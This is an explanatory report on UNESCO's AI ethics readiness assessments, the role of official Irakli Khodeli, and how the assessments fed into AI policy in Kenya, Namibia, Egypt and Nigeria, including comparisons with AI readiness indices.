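# Irakli Khodeli and UNESCO's AI ethics readiness assessments in African countries

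## How the readiness assessment works and what Khodeli's role is

A readiness assessment is a study of how prepared a country is to develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence ethically. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, designed the procedure, called the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), and offers it to any member state that wants it. Each study ends in a report on the country's strengths and gaps, with policy recommendations. Irakli Khodeli, a UNESCO official since 2006, has headed the unit in Paris responsible for this work.

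The assessments follow from UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a non-binding text that member states adopted on 23 November 2021. It sets out values, principles and areas in which governments should act. These states start from very different positions, and in paragraph 49 UNESCO undertook to develop a method to help "interested Member States" with "identifying their status at specific moments of their readiness trajectory". An assessment is therefore voluntary and describes a country at one date.

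The Recommendation also called for a companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, which examines a single AI system, such as one a public body is about to buy. The readiness assessment examines a country's laws, its institutions and the people who staff them. UNESCO describes it as "a diagnostic tool and the first step for targeted capacity building".

UNESCO staff drafted the method, and more than 20 outside experts then revised it in five groups, one for each dimension of the assessment. UNESCO launched the method in Prague in December 2022 and published it in 2023.

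### From request to roadmap

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the questionnaire and an example outline of the work for the UNESCO field offices that run the assessment. Offices may adapt the outline to the country and the budget.

A country enters the programme because its government asks to, or because UNESCO's headquarters and field offices choose it in consultation. UNESCO then seeks high-level political backing, because without it the researchers may not get access to government agencies. At the same time, it assembles a National Stakeholder Team. Ideally this includes a UNESCO specialist from the region, a member of the country's national commission for UNESCO, an official from the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy, officials from other ministries, academics, and representatives of civil society and business. A local consultant or research organisation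 coordinates the team and combines its members' contributions. Where money is short, one consultant may serve several countries.

The assessment publicly starts with a launch event, where politicians declare their support, UNESCO trains the team and the participants agree on a plan with milestones. Ghana held such a launch and expects the results to inform its forthcoming national AI strategy, according to CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*.

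The team then fills in the questionnaire. It opens with general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The remaining questions fall under the assessment's five dimensions. Each dimension has quantitative indicators, many of which UNESCO or the team can fill in beforehand from public databases, and qualitative indicators, which require an answer with documents attached.

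| Dimension | Examples of quantitative indicators | Examples of qualitative indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Scores on a cybersecurity index and on the Open Data Inventory | Is there a national AI strategy? Can courts or regulators request information about how an AI system works? |
| Social and cultural | Gender gap in internet use; gap between town and country | Is there online material for training AI systems in the country's indigenous languages? |
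| Economic | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills; high-tech exports as a share of trade | Does the government have a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market? |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending as a share of GDP; AI-related doctorates per capita | Are there AI courses for the general public, free and in several languages? |
| Technological and infrastructural | Share of people with electricity; distance to the nearest data centre | Does the country take part in setting international AI standards? |

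A "yes" answer leads to more detailed questions. If the country has a national AI strategy, the team must answer ten more, including whether the strategy has a budget, an implementation plan and a body to lead the work. If it has a data protection law, there are eleven. Rumah Pemilu's *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country’s AI Readiness* reports that Khodeli used such a law as his example when he presented the method in Jakarta in May 2024. In his example, the team first establishes whether a law exists or is on the way, and then how well it protects people and gives them control over their data.

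*Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (allAfrica, 2026), a report from Angola's state news agency, describes how the assessment was done there. The study took six months and drew on a nationwide questionnaire, laws and government white papers, and interviews with experts.

Halfway through, the team may hold a workshop to see what is missing. UNESCO expects some data to be hard to get and suggests going back to the senior officials who support the project. Near the end, a wider group reviews the draft report at a validation workshop. In Malawi, the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology organised this workshop with UNESCO's regional office, and officials, development partners and academics attended, according to ITWeb Africa's *Malawi moves to strengthen AI ecosystem*.

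UNESCO sets out the recommendations in a roadmap, which it draws up in consultation with the government. The roadmap lists the institutions that the country should build or strengthen, in line with the country's own priorities. UNESCO wants the team to record why each gap exists, since a shortage of money calls for a different remedy from a political obstacle. The finished report goes to the main national stakeholders and onto UNESCO's online observatory of AI ethics. A government can later ask UNESCO to assess the country again and measure its progress against the roadmap, but is not required to.

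No revised edition of the method appears to have come out since 2023. UNESCO (2025) still presented it as a main tool of the Recommendation in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, and Angola's report of June 2026 has the same five dimensions. According to the Saudi news site Ajel, the method was also on the programme of UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026. Some reconsideration may be under way, because the call for papers for that forum, IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), invited researchers to examine critically how the assessments have worked.

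### Who does the African work and who pays for it

UNESCO appointed the African Observatory on Responsible AI to lead assessments in nine countries in southern and eastern Africa: Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe. The observatory is a project of the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research centre, which worked with ministries and local experts in each country. The centre's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists four of the nine assessments as complete at the time of writing, with Kenya's and South Africa's already public.

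Using one partner for nine countries lets the researchers apply what they learn from one study to the next, but it means that a single group's judgement shapes a large share of what governments in the region read about their own readiness. The centre also trains government policy analysts, advises on national AI policies and publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares 138 countries.

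The clearest record of funding concerns Japan. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, a catalogue by the UN's telecommunications agency, lists the Government of Japan as UNESCO's partner in a project to help Africa and small island developing states benefit from AI while dealing with its ethical risks. The project ran from 2022 to 2024 and used both the readiness assessment and the Ethical Impact Assessment. The catalogue also lists the European Union and the Dutch Digital Infrastructure Authority as UNESCO's partners, but in a separate project on how public authorities supervise AI in the EU and beyond, so that entry is not evidence that European money funded the African assessments.

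The source of the money matters because the scope of an assessment depends on its budget. A well-funded study can have its own consultant, a mid-term workshop and an international expert on call, so two reports with the same five headings may rest on very different amounts of work.

### Khodeli's career and post

Khodeli came to AI through bioethics and the ethics of science. According to his MWC Barcelona speaker biography, *Irakli Khodeli*, he was part of the team for those subjects at UNESCO's Paris headquarters, where he worked on international standards for emerging technologies and helped countries turn them into national policy. From 2015 to 2020 he ran UNESCO's work in the social and human sciences from Jakarta, with governments and civil society groups in Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Timor-Leste. He returned to Paris in 2020 to support the drafting and adoption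 of the Recommendation, and afterwards led the team that helps countries apply it.

UN News (2024) named Khodeli as head of the AI ethics unit in February 2024, as did Tasyarani (2025) in a June 2025 Jakarta Post article, *RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says*. It is unclear whether he still held the post in late 2026. Rumah Pemilu's article on the Jakarta launch gives him his old Indonesian title, but this is probably a mistake, since his own biography indicates that he had left that job four years earlier.

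Two sources document Khodeli's connection with Africa. ITU lists him as the contact for the project with Japan, and the African Union's continental AI strategy lists him among its contributors. Both listings are consistent with a manager's role, since a contact person answers for a project and a contributor to a long strategy may have supplied a paragraph or some comments. Neither listing makes him the author of the country reports on Kenya or Namibia, which are the work of national teams and their research partners.

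### A diagnosis or a ranking

Several international indices of AI readiness existed before UNESCO offered its method. Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued in *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* that those indices serve African states badly. They compared seven frameworks and then studied the policies of Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola directly.

The first problem they found was coverage. Of the African Union's 55 members, Stanford's AI Index included 16 and a corporate index by Cisco included one. The Government AI Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights included 52, but it gave countries low scores where data was missing. Its open data indicator came from a source that covered only 23 African states, and every country without data received a zero instead of "not available". Its engineering education indicator relied on a university ranking in which the only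 African universities were in South Africa and Egypt.

The indices also omitted some government actions. Stanford's 2021 edition listed only Kenya and Tunisia as having announced AI strategies, although Mauritius had published one in 2018 and Egypt in 2019. The indices could overstate a country's readiness too. Mauritius ranked first in Africa on the Oxford Insights index for 2022 and scored decently for data and infrastructure, but Diallo and colleagues found weaknesses in its data rules that the score did not reflect. They called for qualitative studies of individual countries.

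UNESCO's method, which was not among the seven frameworks, is, as designed, very close to what they wanted. It has no formula for an overall score, so a missing figure need not count against a country. If an international database leaves a country out, the team may use local data, even if they are not fully comparable. The follow-up questions on data protection, which cover enforcement and compensation among other things, would have a fair chance of exposing a weakness like the one in Mauritius. A national team is also unlikely to overlook its own government's AI strategy.

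But it only partly answers the objection, because the questionnaire relies on many databases of the same kind, including the Global Data Barometer, the source of the open-data zeros. Other indicators look like poor guides to the state of AI in a low-income country, such as the number of "grandmasters" per capita on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The team has to notice when a figure is misleading and find a better one, which takes time and local knowledge, and both cost money.

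UNESCO states that the aim is not to rank countries, though it allows comparison on specific topics so that countries can learn from one another. Governments and newspapers have gone further, as with the headline figure that Angola is more than 83% prepared. According to allAfrica, UNESCO's national consultant presented a breakdown of 50.9% prepared, 32.7% partially prepared and 16% not prepared. The headline figure evidently adds the first two, and so counts partial preparation as preparation. If the percentages are a plain count of indicators, as the wording suggests, then the lack of an AI law weighs no more than a low number of patents. Angola had scored 24.77 on the 2022 Oxford Insights index, placing 163rd of 181, but the two results can't be compared because they measure different things and are four years apart.

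The useful part of the Angolan study is its list of gaps: too few trained people, poor coordination between ministries and sectors, no guiding national document on AI, and too few graduates in science and engineering. Someone drafting a budget can work from that list, but not from the percentage. *Nigeria Ranks Best in Africa for AI Governance* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Nigeria's government also claimed a ranking, first place in Africa, when its assessment came out in June 2026. UNESCO's method does not rank countries, so it cannot support that claim.

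### What a study with the government inside it can miss

The 2023 text is ambiguous about who is in charge of the assessment. In the main part, UNESCO writes that an independent consultant or research organisation will conduct it with support from the national team. In the annex, the national team leads the assessment, and a consultant "could be hired" to coordinate it. This matters because several members of that team work for the ministries under study.

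In Angola, practice moved a long way towards the second version. The telecommunications ministry initiated the study, and experts linked to the ministry carried it out with UNESCO's support. The study's consultant praised the country's investment in infrastructure, the ministry's own field, including some 28,000 kilometres of optical fibre. There is no sign that anyone softened the results, which include an unflattering finding of poor coordination between ministries, but there is no independent study to check them against.

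There are good reasons to involve officials in the assessment. They know which office holds which figures and can get them released. A government is also more likely to act on a roadmap it helped write than on one written by outsiders. Official participation probably improves the answers to questions such as what laws exist or how many schools have computers.

It helps much less with questions about the government's own conduct. Officials have reasons to answer generously when asked whether the state tells citizens that an algorithm has assessed them. Many of the follow-up questions are about whether anyone has evaluated a law's effectiveness, and a truthful "no" leaves open whether the law works. The assessment also includes no audit of the AI systems that agencies run.

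Gaps in the answers are hard to interpret for the same reason. UNESCO accepts that a team may be unable to answer every question, provided it covers each category. A blank can mean that nobody in the country collects the figure, which is a problem of statistical capacity, or that an agency has it but would not share it, which is a problem of openness. Unless the team records the reason, the published report will look the same in both cases.

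## Kenya and Namibia: assessments made before a national AI strategy

Kenya and Namibia each completed a readiness assessment before they had a national AI strategy, so officials could draw on the results when writing one. Kenya published its strategy nine months after its assessment came out. Namibia's assessment came out in August 2025, and by late 2026 the country had opened a national AI institute but apparently still had no strategy.

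### Kenya's assessment and the Nairobi forum

The African Observatory on Responsible AI led the Kenyan study. UNESCO presented the report at the Eastern African Sub-Regional Forum on Artificial Intelligence, which Kenya hosted in Nairobi from 24 to 26 June 2024. UNESCO held the forum under Flagship Programme 4, the part of its 2022–2029 strategy for Africa that covers new technologies and the Recommendation, and put attendance at around 500, in person and online (UNESCO, 2024). *Kenya Hosts The Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum for Artificial Intelligence*, by the Kenya Delegation to UNESCO, gives higher figures of 13 ministers and over 700 participants.

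In an agreed closing statement for the region, participants called for each government to have a data governance framework, with essential data sets in national data centres, and enough transparency about algorithms for the public to oversee them. They also wanted pan-African data sets, protected from exploitation by third parties. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, proposed an East African mechanism to coordinate work on the Recommendation and on the advice in the country assessments.

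The Kenyan delegation said that a key recommendation of the country's own assessment was to develop a national AI strategy, and that this work had already begun. According to allAfrica, Kenya's ambassador to UNESCO, Peter Ngure, also read out advice to invest more in infrastructure and to set up technology hubs and incubation centres. allAfrica presents this as UNESCO's advice to Kenya, but Ngure was speaking at the close of a regional forum, so some of it may come from the regional statement.

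### What Kenya's strategy took from the assessment

Kenya unveiled its strategy on 27 March 2025, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) has a readiness section with a table of UNESCO's findings under the five dimensions. The table omits the assessment's recommendations, so the best comparison is between the findings and the strategy's objectives.

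| Area | Finding of the assessment | Plans in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Problems with sharing and access are a significant barrier to AI innovation | A national data policy; a legal framework for sharing; common standards across ministries; "data labs" with clean data sets for researchers |
| Infrastructure | 22.71 million internet users in early 2024, a penetration rate of 40.8%; at least 2G coverage for all but 2% of people; 5G access at 0.6% | Broadband expansion; three AI-capable data centres within five years; more green power; local assembly of devices |
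| Skills | Few AI courses; demand for ICT and AI skills far above supply | AI and data science at all levels of schooling; common AI courses in tertiary education; training for trainers; work visas that favour AI specialists |
| Law | The Data Protection Act of 2019 covers automated decisions, but Kenya needs comprehensive rules specific to AI | A national policy on AI and emerging technologies; a "soft" regulatory framework first; an AI act later |

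On data, infrastructure and skills, the plans follow the findings closely. The hubs and incubators that Ngure mentioned are there too.

The government departed furthest from the assessment on law. The assessors saw a need for comprehensive AI-specific regulation, but the government chose to begin with soft rules and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and to write an act "as AI matures in Kenya". Its own consultations probably explain the difference. Focus group participants had warned that overregulation could stifle innovation, particularly in small companies, and respondents to an online survey disagreed about whether rules should come before or after the technology had developed.

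Some of the strategy's plans, such as a national semiconductor plant within five years, have no counterpart in the findings. The plan to tighten requirements on where Kenyan data is stored seems to come more from the focus groups, where people repeatedly raised the country's dependence on foreign data centres.

The strategy reflects other findings only slightly. The assessors reported a gender gap in internet use. The strategy includes a framework for including women and a count of women working in AI, but its broadband indicator measures only coverage. Nearly everyone in Kenya already had some mobile signal while well under half the population was online, so more coverage may do little for women who can't afford a device or a data plan. The strategy also includes cheaper, locally assembled devices, which could help more.

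The assessors also stressed that Kenya needed stronger institutions and more trained people to enforce its laws. The government planned ethics training for public employees and new bodies, including an AI risk and safety institute. The governance projects include nothing specific for Kenya's existing regulators, such as the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner.

The government's plan to make an ethical impact assessment mandatory for AI in the public sector resembles UNESCO's work, which includes a companion tool of the same name for assessing individual AI systems. But the strategy does not credit UNESCO with the idea, and impact assessments are common in AI policy elsewhere.

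### Kenya since the strategy

In 2026 Kenya still had no AI law in force, according to *Outpaced by Its Own Ambition*, an analysis by the African internet policy organisation CIPESA. An Artificial Intelligence Bill was under discussion and had raised concerns about overregulation and censorship. The bill also fits poorly with the government's plan to start with soft rules. The government expected to have its AI policy and a data governance policy in place by July 2026, but it is unclear whether it met that date.

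The data problem persists. *Strengthening Kenya's Data Ecosystem for AI*, a study by the mobile industry association GSMA, describes Kenyan data as fragmented, uneven in quality and often inaccessible, with weak incentives to share it. Research funding is also a weakness. The assessors had asked for more investment, and the strategy includes a national innovation fund, but the International Science Council (2026) found that most funding for AI research in Kenya still came from foreign grants and multinational companies.

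UNESCO has continued to work on skills in Kenya since the assessment. In November 2025 it launched an online course on AI in government with the University of Oxford, and the Kenya School of Government offers the course to senior officials, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Kenya Accelerates Governance-Led AI Transformation* (2026). It is hard to tell from this whether the assessment changed the government's own spending on training.

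### Namibia's assessment

In 2022, before UNESCO's study began, a national task force in Namibia on the "fourth industrial revolution", a common label for AI and related technologies, reported limited digital infrastructure, a shortage of skilled workers and a need for clear policies. It recommended a national AI institute.

The same year, Namibia hosted UNESCO's forum on AI for southern Africa, where ministers responsible for communication, digital technology and higher education produced the Windhoek Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Southern Africa. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, summarises the statement in *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The ministers recommended data protection laws, investment in connectivity, innovation hubs and stronger science and technology education. They also wanted AI that reflected local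 values and conditions.

Namibia's assessment was under way by April 2024 (Kadhila, *UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment underway in Namibia*, 2024). The National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST), the state body that coordinates and funds research, produced it with UNESCO and the education ministry. The Government of Japan supported the work, according to *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (TechAfrica News, 2025). The commission's chief executive, Anicia Peters, presented the results at a UNESCO forum in Bangkok in June 2025 (Future Media News, *National Commission on Research, Science and Technology presents AI readiness*, 2025). The launch in Namibia followed in August.

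The assessment found that Namibia had no rules specific to AI and only a draft data protection law. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation also highlighted the lack of laws on AI procurement. Without such rules, agencies buying AI systems have no common standard for what to ask suppliers, such as how a system was tested or who is responsible for its mistakes.

Responsibility for digital matters was also split among several bodies. The ICT ministry sets digital policy and oversees the communications regulator, the education ministry handles innovation, the NCRST covers science, and the prime minister's office manages the public sector's technology and data. CIPIT notes that the assessors found unclear mandates and overlapping duties, which risked agencies duplicating each other's work.

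Access to the internet was unequal. In a speech her deputy read at the launch, the education minister, Sanet Steenkamp, spoke of divides by gender, geography, income and disability, according to Shalihaxwe's *AI readiness stalled by policy shortfall*. In 2023 only 1,311 of 2,004 schools, or 65.4%, had an internet connection. *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* (Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen, 2026) quotes that figure from the assessment and compares it with mobile 3G coverage of 92.7%, which comes from another source. Although all three work for the NCRST, they acknowledge these gaps and describe electricity in rural and remote areas as a fundamental problem.

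The assessors also reported a lack of curated data for AI, low public awareness and limited expertise, including among policymakers. They called for AI-specific regulation and a "national responsible AI institute", according to van der Walt in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*. They wanted parliament to pass the pending bills on data protection and cybercrime, and recommended rules on transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. At the launch, the organisers said a national AI strategy and a cross-sector advisory council would follow, Gaiseb reported in *Namibia assesses AI readiness*.

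In the commentary *AI is more than a readiness assessment report*, also published in The Namibian as *Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report*, Amugongo (2025) objected that the assessment offered little new. Calls for an institute, better digital skills, stronger infrastructure and ethical rules had been on the country's agenda for three or four years. The objection is largely right about the main recommendations. A second assessment of the same problems can still be useful if it adds details, such as which ministries overlap, or gets a stalled proposal moving. Whether it did so in Namibia depends on what happened to each recommendation.

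### One gap followed through: data protection

The recommendation for a data protection law is the easiest to trace. It begins with a question in UNESCO's questionnaire about whether such a law exists. Namibia had only a Data Protection Bill from 2023, so the answer was no.

The assessors therefore found that people in Namibia lacked the protection that wide use of AI would require. According to CIPIT, the bill would regulate both manual and automated processing of personal data and give people a remedy against profiling, discriminatory algorithms and misuse of their data. It would also create a supervisory authority for all sectors, according to Chambers and Partners' legal guide *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). The assessors recommended that Namibia enact the bill.

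The government was already working on the data protection bill when the assessment launched in August 2025. Two months earlier, the speaker of the National Assembly, Saara Kuugongelwa-Amadhila, had listed it among laws in preparation (The Brief, *Namibia finalising AI, data security laws*, 2025). In August, the ICT minister, Emma Theofelus, announced that the ministry would table the bill in September (The Brief, *Namibia's Data Protection Bill to be tabled in September*, 2025).

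The bill then seems to have stalled. CGTN (2026) reported that in January 2026 the government was promising to fast-track its "long-delayed" legislation on cybercrime and data protection. Kaira's *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament* cites 2026/27 budget papers showing that the cabinet committee on legislation had approved the data protection bill and that it had gone to the justice ministry for further review. Chambers and Partners still called it "forthcoming" in the 2026 guide.

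There is no sign that parliament had passed the bill by late 2026, so Namibia apparently still has no general data protection law. If UNESCO repeated the study now, the team would probably have to give the same answer and leave the follow-up questions blank. The committee's approval was progress, but the assessment may have added some pressure at most, because the draft is older than the assessment and the minister's timetable came within days of the launch.

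### The institute, the strategy and the council

Whitehead (2026) reports in *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* that the NCRST opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026, organised around four gaps that the assessment had identified. Earlier in the year, Peters and colleagues had still described the institute as a proposal.

The assessment therefore had a visible effect on what the institute is meant to do, but the idea for an institute dates from the 2022 task force. Namibia's national development plan for 2025 to 2031 also calls for an AI research centre. The NCRST helped to produce the study that called for an institute and then opened one, so it was partly acting on its own recommendation, although that does not make the advice wrong.

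The NCRST was still leading the preparation of the national AI strategy when Peters and colleagues wrote in 2026, and nothing indicates that the government has published it since. The advisory council is harder to trace. According to iAfrica, the speaker had already mentioned plans for an AI council, technical working groups, a national strategy and an AI bill in the same June 2025 speech. The NCRST's working group has members from several sectors and has specialist committees on research, data and skills. It does some of what a council would do, but it contributed to the assessment, so it cannot be a result of it.

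Shiimi (2026) reported in *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants* that in October 2026 the cabinet told the ICT ministry and the prime minister's office to write an internal policy on how civil servants use AI. Such a policy could give officials some of the guidance they lack, but it would not replace procurement rules or training for policymakers. There is no evidence that the cabinet acted because of the assessment.

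The Namibia University of Science and Technology now offers the country's first bachelor's degree in AI, with support from the Bank of Namibia, and the NCRST is using UNESCO money to bring coding and AI into school curricula. Peters and colleagues present the degree as an answer to the shortage of experts that the assessment found. The 2022 task force had already found the same shortage, so the university might have introduced the degree even without the assessment.

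### How far the assessments shaped policy

Kenya's AI strategy prints the UNESCO assessment's findings and cites readiness assessments as evidence that the country invests too little in AI research, which proves that the government used the assessment. It is much harder to show that any of the strategy's objectives exist because of UNESCO. The National Digital Master Plan for 2022–2032 had already called for an AI strategy. The government also had interviews, focus groups, town hall meetings, a survey and the 2023 Oxford Insights index, and much of this evidence supported the same conclusions. In the acknowledgements, the government thanks German, EU, Canadian and British partners by name but not UNESCO.

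Regulation is the most revealing case because the assessment and some participants in the consultation disagreed about it. The government put off a comprehensive law, as the more cautious participants had wanted. This suggests that the assessment had less influence where others disagreed with it.

Namibia has produced less policy so far, but the institute is a more specific result than anything in Kenya's strategy, because its structure reportedly comes from the assessment's findings. The assessment will probably shape Namibia's strategy too, since the commission that helped write the assessment is now writing the strategy. It is only plausible that the assessment influenced the data protection bill and the policy for civil servants, because the bill came before the assessment and the cabinet had enough reasons of its own to regulate its staff's use of AI.

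## Egypt and Nigeria: assessments made alongside existing AI plans

Egypt and Nigeria were both well into planning for AI when their readiness assessments came out, which limits what the assessments could have influenced. Kenya's assessment, by contrast, supplied findings for a strategy that had not yet been written.

| Step | Egypt | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI strategy | January 2025 | Under way by 2024; current version dated 2025 |
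| Work on the assessment begins | February 2025 | 2024 |
| Validation of the draft | No date reported | August 2025 |
| Launch of the report | September 2025 | June 2026 |

### Egypt's plans before the assessment

In 2019 Egypt set up a National Council for Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the country's first AI strategy. Farahat (2026), in *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research*, dates the strategy's launch to 2021, while the OECD (2024) dates it to 2019. In 2023 the council issued a charter for responsible AI, covering transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight.

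The second strategy, for 2025 to 2030, came out in January 2025. In it the council promised a comprehensive regulatory system for AI and the "nucleus" of a regulatory body. It also planned a research fund and a centre for responsible AI.

While preparing this second strategy, the council had outside advice available from an OECD review of Egypt, published in May 2024, which included a gap analysis against the OECD's own AI principles. UNESCO's study started only after the strategy was out. *Egypt's MCIT, UNESCO launch national AI Readiness Assessment* (El Sayed, 2025) reported the start on 17 February 2025.

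The first consultations divided the subject into four areas instead of UNESCO's usual five dimensions, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts AI Readiness Assessment Methodology consultation*. The four areas were policy and legislation, culture and society, the economy, and scientific research together with infrastructure.

### What officials reported from Egypt's assessment

The communications minister, Amr Talaat, launched the report in Giza in September 2025. The European Union paid for the study, and EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025) describes it as an analysis of Egypt's legal, policy, institutional and technical landscape. The report was not yet public at the launch, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*, so the first news stories relied on what officials said about it. UNESCO has since published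 it.

The officials' summary used three priority areas instead of the five dimensions. *Egypt, UNESCO and EU Unveil Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (Benamara, 2025) lists them as regulatory frameworks, institutional structures and capacity building. The first two belong to the legal and regulatory dimension, and capacity building mostly concerns education and skills. The strategy already had plans for all three.

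On the economic dimension, Benamara mentions only what AI could do for Egypt, such as creating jobs and lowering living costs through more efficient services. These potential benefits don't show much about how ready the economy is now. Benamara barely mentions the social and cultural dimension.

Benamara also credits Egypt with several strengths:

- policies on open data and on using cloud services first
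- AI applications in the courts and in health care
- a plan to train 30,000 specialised engineers by 2030

It is unclear whether the assessors or the ministry singled these out. The roadmap's source is also unclear, since Benamara calls it "Egypt's strategic roadmap", which could mean UNESCO's advice or the government's own strategy. The roadmap has six pillars: governance, data, AI applications, computing power, capacity building, and awareness and innovation.

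As the assessment's lead expert, Farahat is a better guide to the remaining gaps. Writing about AI in science in 2026, Farahat argued that Egypt still needed comprehensive frameworks for AI governance, data protection and the ethics of deploying AI. Egypt also had no national strategy or guideline for AI in research, although Cairo University had adopted its own policy in 2024 and the Supreme Council of Universities had issued guidelines. These are one expert's views on a narrower subject and can't replace the assessment's findings, but they agree with those findings on regulation.

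Egypt has moved further on data. In September 2025, the month of the launch, the council published an open data policy that gives researchers and companies more material to work with. Farahat calls it the first comprehensive national framework for opening up non-sensitive government data. The council also established a personal data protection centre in 2025 to protect people whose data agencies and companies hold.

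### Nigeria's strategy and its assessment

Nigeria's AI strategy and its readiness assessment were developed over the same period. The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) marked the strategy's second anniversary in April 2026 with *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026), which dates the strategy's beginnings to 2024. The version that outside researchers now cite is dated 2025. UNESCO had been working with Nigeria on the assessment since 2024, with EU funding, according to Iyorkegh's *UNESCO, EU Back Nigeria's Ethical Digital Transformation Drive*.

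National participants validated the draft in Abuja in August 2025. A speaker there called the validation "a beginning" and asked ministries, institutions and communities to carry out the recommendations together, according to *UN set to bolster AI operations in Nigeria*. The launch came ten months later, on a Monday, apparently 22 June 2026. Mike describes the result as the first comprehensive assessment of Nigeria's readiness in *Nigeria Eyes African Leadership in Ethical AI as UNESCO Unveils Readiness Report*.

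Press reports of the launch quote many speeches but include very few findings. Ikram Tolba of the EU delegation gave the most specific diagnosis, saying, "The bottleneck is infrastructure and capital access." Tolba explicitly ruled out vision, regulation and talent as the problem. Other evidence supports the point about infrastructure, but Tolba was speaking for a funder that offers infrastructure and capital. In the same speech, Tolba said that the EU had reached its goal of mobilising €860 million for Nigeria's digital economy in 2025, and that commitments including those of member states totalled about €1.6 billion.

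Tolba also gave Nigeria's AI readiness as 47.9, without naming the source. The figure is almost certainly not from UNESCO, which gives no overall score. It would fit the Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, in which Egypt scored 57.5 and ranked about twenty places above Nigeria.

Some of the report's contents are public through the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID), which features in it. The assessors mapped the civil society groups active in Nigerian AI, and *UNESCO Names CJID Among Key Players Shaping Nigeria's AI Ecosystem* (Ezeugwu, 2026) reports that they placed CJID under two headings: AI literacy and inclusion, and public awareness and advocacy. The map is useful to a ministry that wants to know whom to consult, but it doesn't show whether the ministry consults them.

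The Nigerian officials at the launch mostly connected the assessment to work they were already doing. Olorunfemi, in *UNESCO,partners present AI report to strengthen ethical use*, gives their responses in some detail:

- The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, called it an honest assessment, in a speech read by the head of the national AI centre, and pointed to a planned 90,000-kilometre fibre network and a programme to train three million people in technical skills.
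- The head of the civil service, Didi Walson-Jack, said the report highlighted an AI platform that federal civil servants use for administrative work, and asked that the recommendations become practical policies.
- The data protection commissioner, Vincent Olatunji, said the assessment agreed with the commission's own roadmap, and that AI readiness could not be separated from data governance, privacy and cybersecurity.

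In the quoted remarks, the officials respond to the recommendations in general. None of them accepts a particular recommendation, sets a date for one or promises money for it.

Khodeli is not mentioned in these accounts of the two launches. In Giza the senior UNESCO speaker was Lidia Brito, an assistant director-general. In Abuja it was Dafna Feinholz, UNESCO's chief of section for the ethics of science and technology, who praised Nigeria as one of the first African countries to undertake an assessment.

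### Nigeria's claim to be the best in Africa

Whitehead reports that the government claimed at the Abuja launch that Nigeria ranked best in Africa for AI governance, citing a large climb in an index. This was probably the Government AI Readiness Index, because the head of the AI centre, Bunmi Ajala, told the same audience that Nigeria had risen from 141st to 72nd in that index in three years.

That index does not put Nigeria first in Africa. The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria ranks 72nd in AI readiness as Egypt leads region* has Egypt first on the continent in the 2025 edition, at 51st in the world, with Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius also ahead of Nigeria. (Farahat gives Egypt's place as 41st, but Egypt's own communications ministry also says 51st.)

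The claim was about governance, so it could refer to part of the index rather than the overall rank. Nigeria did much better on policy capacity than it did overall, ranking 35th in the world. But Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* reports that Egypt had a perfect score on that measure, so Nigeria was not first in Africa there either. Nigeria may have led Africa on the index's separate governance pillar, but Ajala is not quoted as saying so.

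An index that does rank Nigeria first came out about two weeks later. According to Financial Nigeria, the Global Index on Responsible AI was released in Cape Town on 8 July 2026 and placed the country 38th in the world. It gives the government's claim better support than the claim had at the launch in June, but officials could not have relied on it then unless they had seen the results early. The readiness assessment does not rank countries, so it could at most support a statement about Nigeria's own strengths.

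| | Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Oxford Insights, a consultancy | Global Center on AI Governance, a research centre |
| Subject | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | Government rules and actions, and work by others, that support responsible AI |
| Countries | 195 | 135 |
| Nigeria's world rank | 72nd | 38th |
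| Nigeria's place in Africa | Behind Egypt, Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius | First |
| Weak points | AI infrastructure; use of AI in the public sector | Use of AI in public services |

The two results are compatible because a country can have good rules for AI and still lack the computers, electricity and data to use it much. The Oxford Insights index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) has separate pillars for infrastructure, public sector adoption and the state of the AI industry. The responsible AI index is closer to the subject of UNESCO's Recommendation, with dimensions for trust and safety, inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, and AI in public services.

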